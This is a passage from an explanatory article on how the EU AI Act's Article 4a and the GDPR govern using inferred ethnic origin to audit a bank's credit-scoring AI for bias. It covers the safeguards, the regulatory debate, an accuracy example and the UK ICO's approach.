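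Synthetic data won't help much either. A synthetic copy of the bank's file would have no column for ethnic origin, because the original has none. Testing the program on invented applicants who differ only in name won't help if the program doesn't use names.

**Limits on reuse.** The bank must put technical limits on reuse and apply up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). It could calculate the probabilities, remove the names and addresses, and keep the file on a system that its credit and marketing departments can't search. The encryption that LinkedIn uses would offer stronger protection.

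**Limits on access.** Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the bank must control and document their access. Employees who decide on loans should not have access.

**No other parties.** The bank must not let other parties receive or see the data. This is the most awkward condition in practice, because the bank can't send the inferred origins to the software company, which may be the only one able to repair the program. The bank could presumably send group totals that identify nobody. Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the bank could hire an outside auditor to work on its instructions. The same wording is also a problem for proposals to have a trusted third party hold people's demographic data.

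The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. It would therefore have to infer everyone's origin again for next year's test. If someone later disputes the result, the bank will have its totals but not the individual guesses used to calculate them.

The bank must record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not have served the same purpose. It doesn't need approval before it starts.

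These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's ordinary rules. For example, the bank still needs a general legal basis for using applicants' data and must tell them what it does with the data.

### The dispute over widening the exception

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presented the change as making it easier to comply with data protection law. The adopted regulation gives a fuller justification. Deployers can cause bias too, as the Belgian bank might by choosing its own cut-off score. Systems outside the high-risk category can also do harm, and the regulation's example is tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.

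This is a good reason to cover more systems, but the Commission did not compare it with the risks in an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments too technical to need one. That reasoning is hard to accept for Article 4a, which extends an exception for the makers of certain systems to potentially every organisation that uses AI.

The EU's data-protection authorities responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. The EDPB is a board of the national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. Both bodies supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than testing for it does. But they asked for tighter limits, and the final text met most of their requests.

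| What the authorities asked for | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary", which the Commission had weakened to "necessary" | Restores it for every type of system |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow processing only where the harm is serious enough | Repeats the harms listed in Article 10, but sets no separate test of seriousness |
| Give examples of other systems that would justify it | Gives one, tools for public permits and licences |
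| Make clear whether the extension creates a duty to test | States that it does not |

Civil-society groups wanted lawmakers to reject the change. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues that the change will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The organisations consider pseudonymisation weak protection because advanced AI tools can re-identify people from coded records. They also point out that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the AI Act's other duties, so regulators are less likely to notice misuse. A separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, could add further exceptions for AI developers.

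The European Disability Forum (EDF) objects in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that organisations can use people's sensitive data without consent and will often judge for themselves when they need it. According to EDF, Europe's equality bodies and human-rights institutions warned that the change could normalise large-scale collection of such data. Their objections are in Equinet and ENNHRI's *Equinet-ENNHRI Statement on the Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposals* (2026). More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data.

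The final text does not exclude children or require consent, and it still lists pseudonymisation among the safeguards. The objection that organisations judge for themselves whether they need the data is a strong one. A data-protection authority can ask to see the bank's written reasons, but only if it learns that the bank is inferring ethnic origin.

EDF also warns of turning "inclusion into extraction". For example, developers could use recordings of sign language and atypical speech to improve products that they then sell. This objection applies less to the bank, which asks applicants for nothing new and may not use the guesses for anything else. It has more force for an audit of disability discrimination, which would usually need real health data because disability can't be inferred from a surname. Since Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, a developer might use those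 data to retrain a system.

### Can a poor guess be strictly necessary?

A wrong guess is still sensitive data, so the prohibition applies even if the bank's guesses are inaccurate. But the bank could lose the exception if its guesses are too inaccurate to reveal bias, because the exception requires the data to be necessary for finding bias.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 applications and labels 1,500 of the applicants as being of Moroccan origin. Half of these labels are right, and a tenth of the other 8,500 applicants are also of Moroccan origin. If the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the measured gap in approval rates is 50% − 10% = 40% of the true gap, so a 5-point gap would appear as 2 points. With approval rates of about 70%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a 2-point gap is not statistically significant. With 40,000 applications, the standard error falls to 0.6 points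 and the same gap is significant.

Equally inaccurate guesses could therefore fail the necessity test at a small bank and pass it at a large one. The large bank would have the better legal case because it had guessed the origins of 30,000 more people, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of using no more personal data than necessary.

An auditor can get a useful answer from guesses that are wrong about many individuals, as in the study of IRS audits. But those researchers had voter records to check for patterns in their errors. Many European countries don't record ethnicity in their censuses, so the bank might have neither such records nor a reliable table of surnames by origin. It would then struggle to show that its guesses are related to people's actual ethnicity.

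The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose they serve. If the bank labels the applicant with Tunisian roots "Moroccan", it records something false about her. A probability is easier to defend, because it can be true that 67% of people with her surname and address are of Moroccan origin even though she isn't. This is a legal reason to prefer the weighted estimator to labels, although even a correct probability can produce a wrong estimate of the gap. The court's rulings on inferred data don't resolve this, because they concern when the prohibition applies, not how accurate permitted processing must be.

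### Inferring or collecting

Article 4a lets organisations "process" special categories of data but doesn't mention collection or inference. The GDPR defines processing as practically any operation on personal data, which would include both. The court's rulings also support this reading, because if deducing someone's origin counts as processing under the prohibition, it should also count as processing under the exception.

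The EDPB and EDPS insist, however, that exceptions to the prohibition must be narrow, so a court could limit Article 4a to sensitive data that an organisation already holds. The wording of Article 4a is weak evidence that lawmakers meant to leave inference out, because it uses "process", which is broader than "deduce or infer". The AI Act uses the latter phrase when it bans AI systems that sort individuals by race using biometric data such as facial images.

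The biometric ban could make it illegal for a European auditor to use face recognition to classify photographs by race, as the researchers did in the Lendio study, whatever the auditor's purpose. An exemption for labelling lawfully acquired sets of images might cover such work. The ban doesn't cover guessing race from names and addresses, because they are not biometric data.

Article 4a also sets no preference between asking applicants for their ethnic origin and inferring it. Its rule about substitutes concerns whether other data could replace sensitive data, and ethnic origin is sensitive whether the applicant states it or the bank infers it. Strict necessity might still require the bank to try a voluntary survey first, since the answers would be more accurate and applicants could refuse. If few people replied, as at LinkedIn, the bank could explain why a survey was not enough. The EDPB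 and the Commission planned to publish joint guidelines in 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together, which could clarify these points.

### The British approach

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used to treat an inference as special category data if it was made with reasonable certainty, but not if it was an "educated guess", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data*. In April 2024 the ICO dropped certainty as a factor, as its *What is special category data?* explains, though it described the change as a clearer account of the same policy.

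Under the current guidance, the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on intention. It counts if an organisation means to infer something in a special category, or to treat people differently because of such an inference, whatever the level of confidence. The ICO's *Special category data* gives ethnic origin as an example.

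An auditor using BISG intends to infer ethnic origin, so the inference counts as sensitive data in both Britain and the EU. It also counted under the old guidance, which exempted deliberate inferences from the certainty rule. The British and EU approaches differ when a bank holds a list of surnames but does not plan to infer anything from it. Under the ICO's test, that list is not sensitive data, while the CJEU treats the bank's purpose as irrelevant.

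A British auditor also needs either a specific legal condition for the processing or valid explicit consent. According to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*, an auditor with neither may not process the data, however good the reason. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 provides such a condition for monitoring whether different groups, including ethnic groups, receive equal opportunity or treatment. The condition isn't limited to AI systems, and it lets people require an organisation in writing to stop using their data this way, a right that Article 4a doesn't contain.
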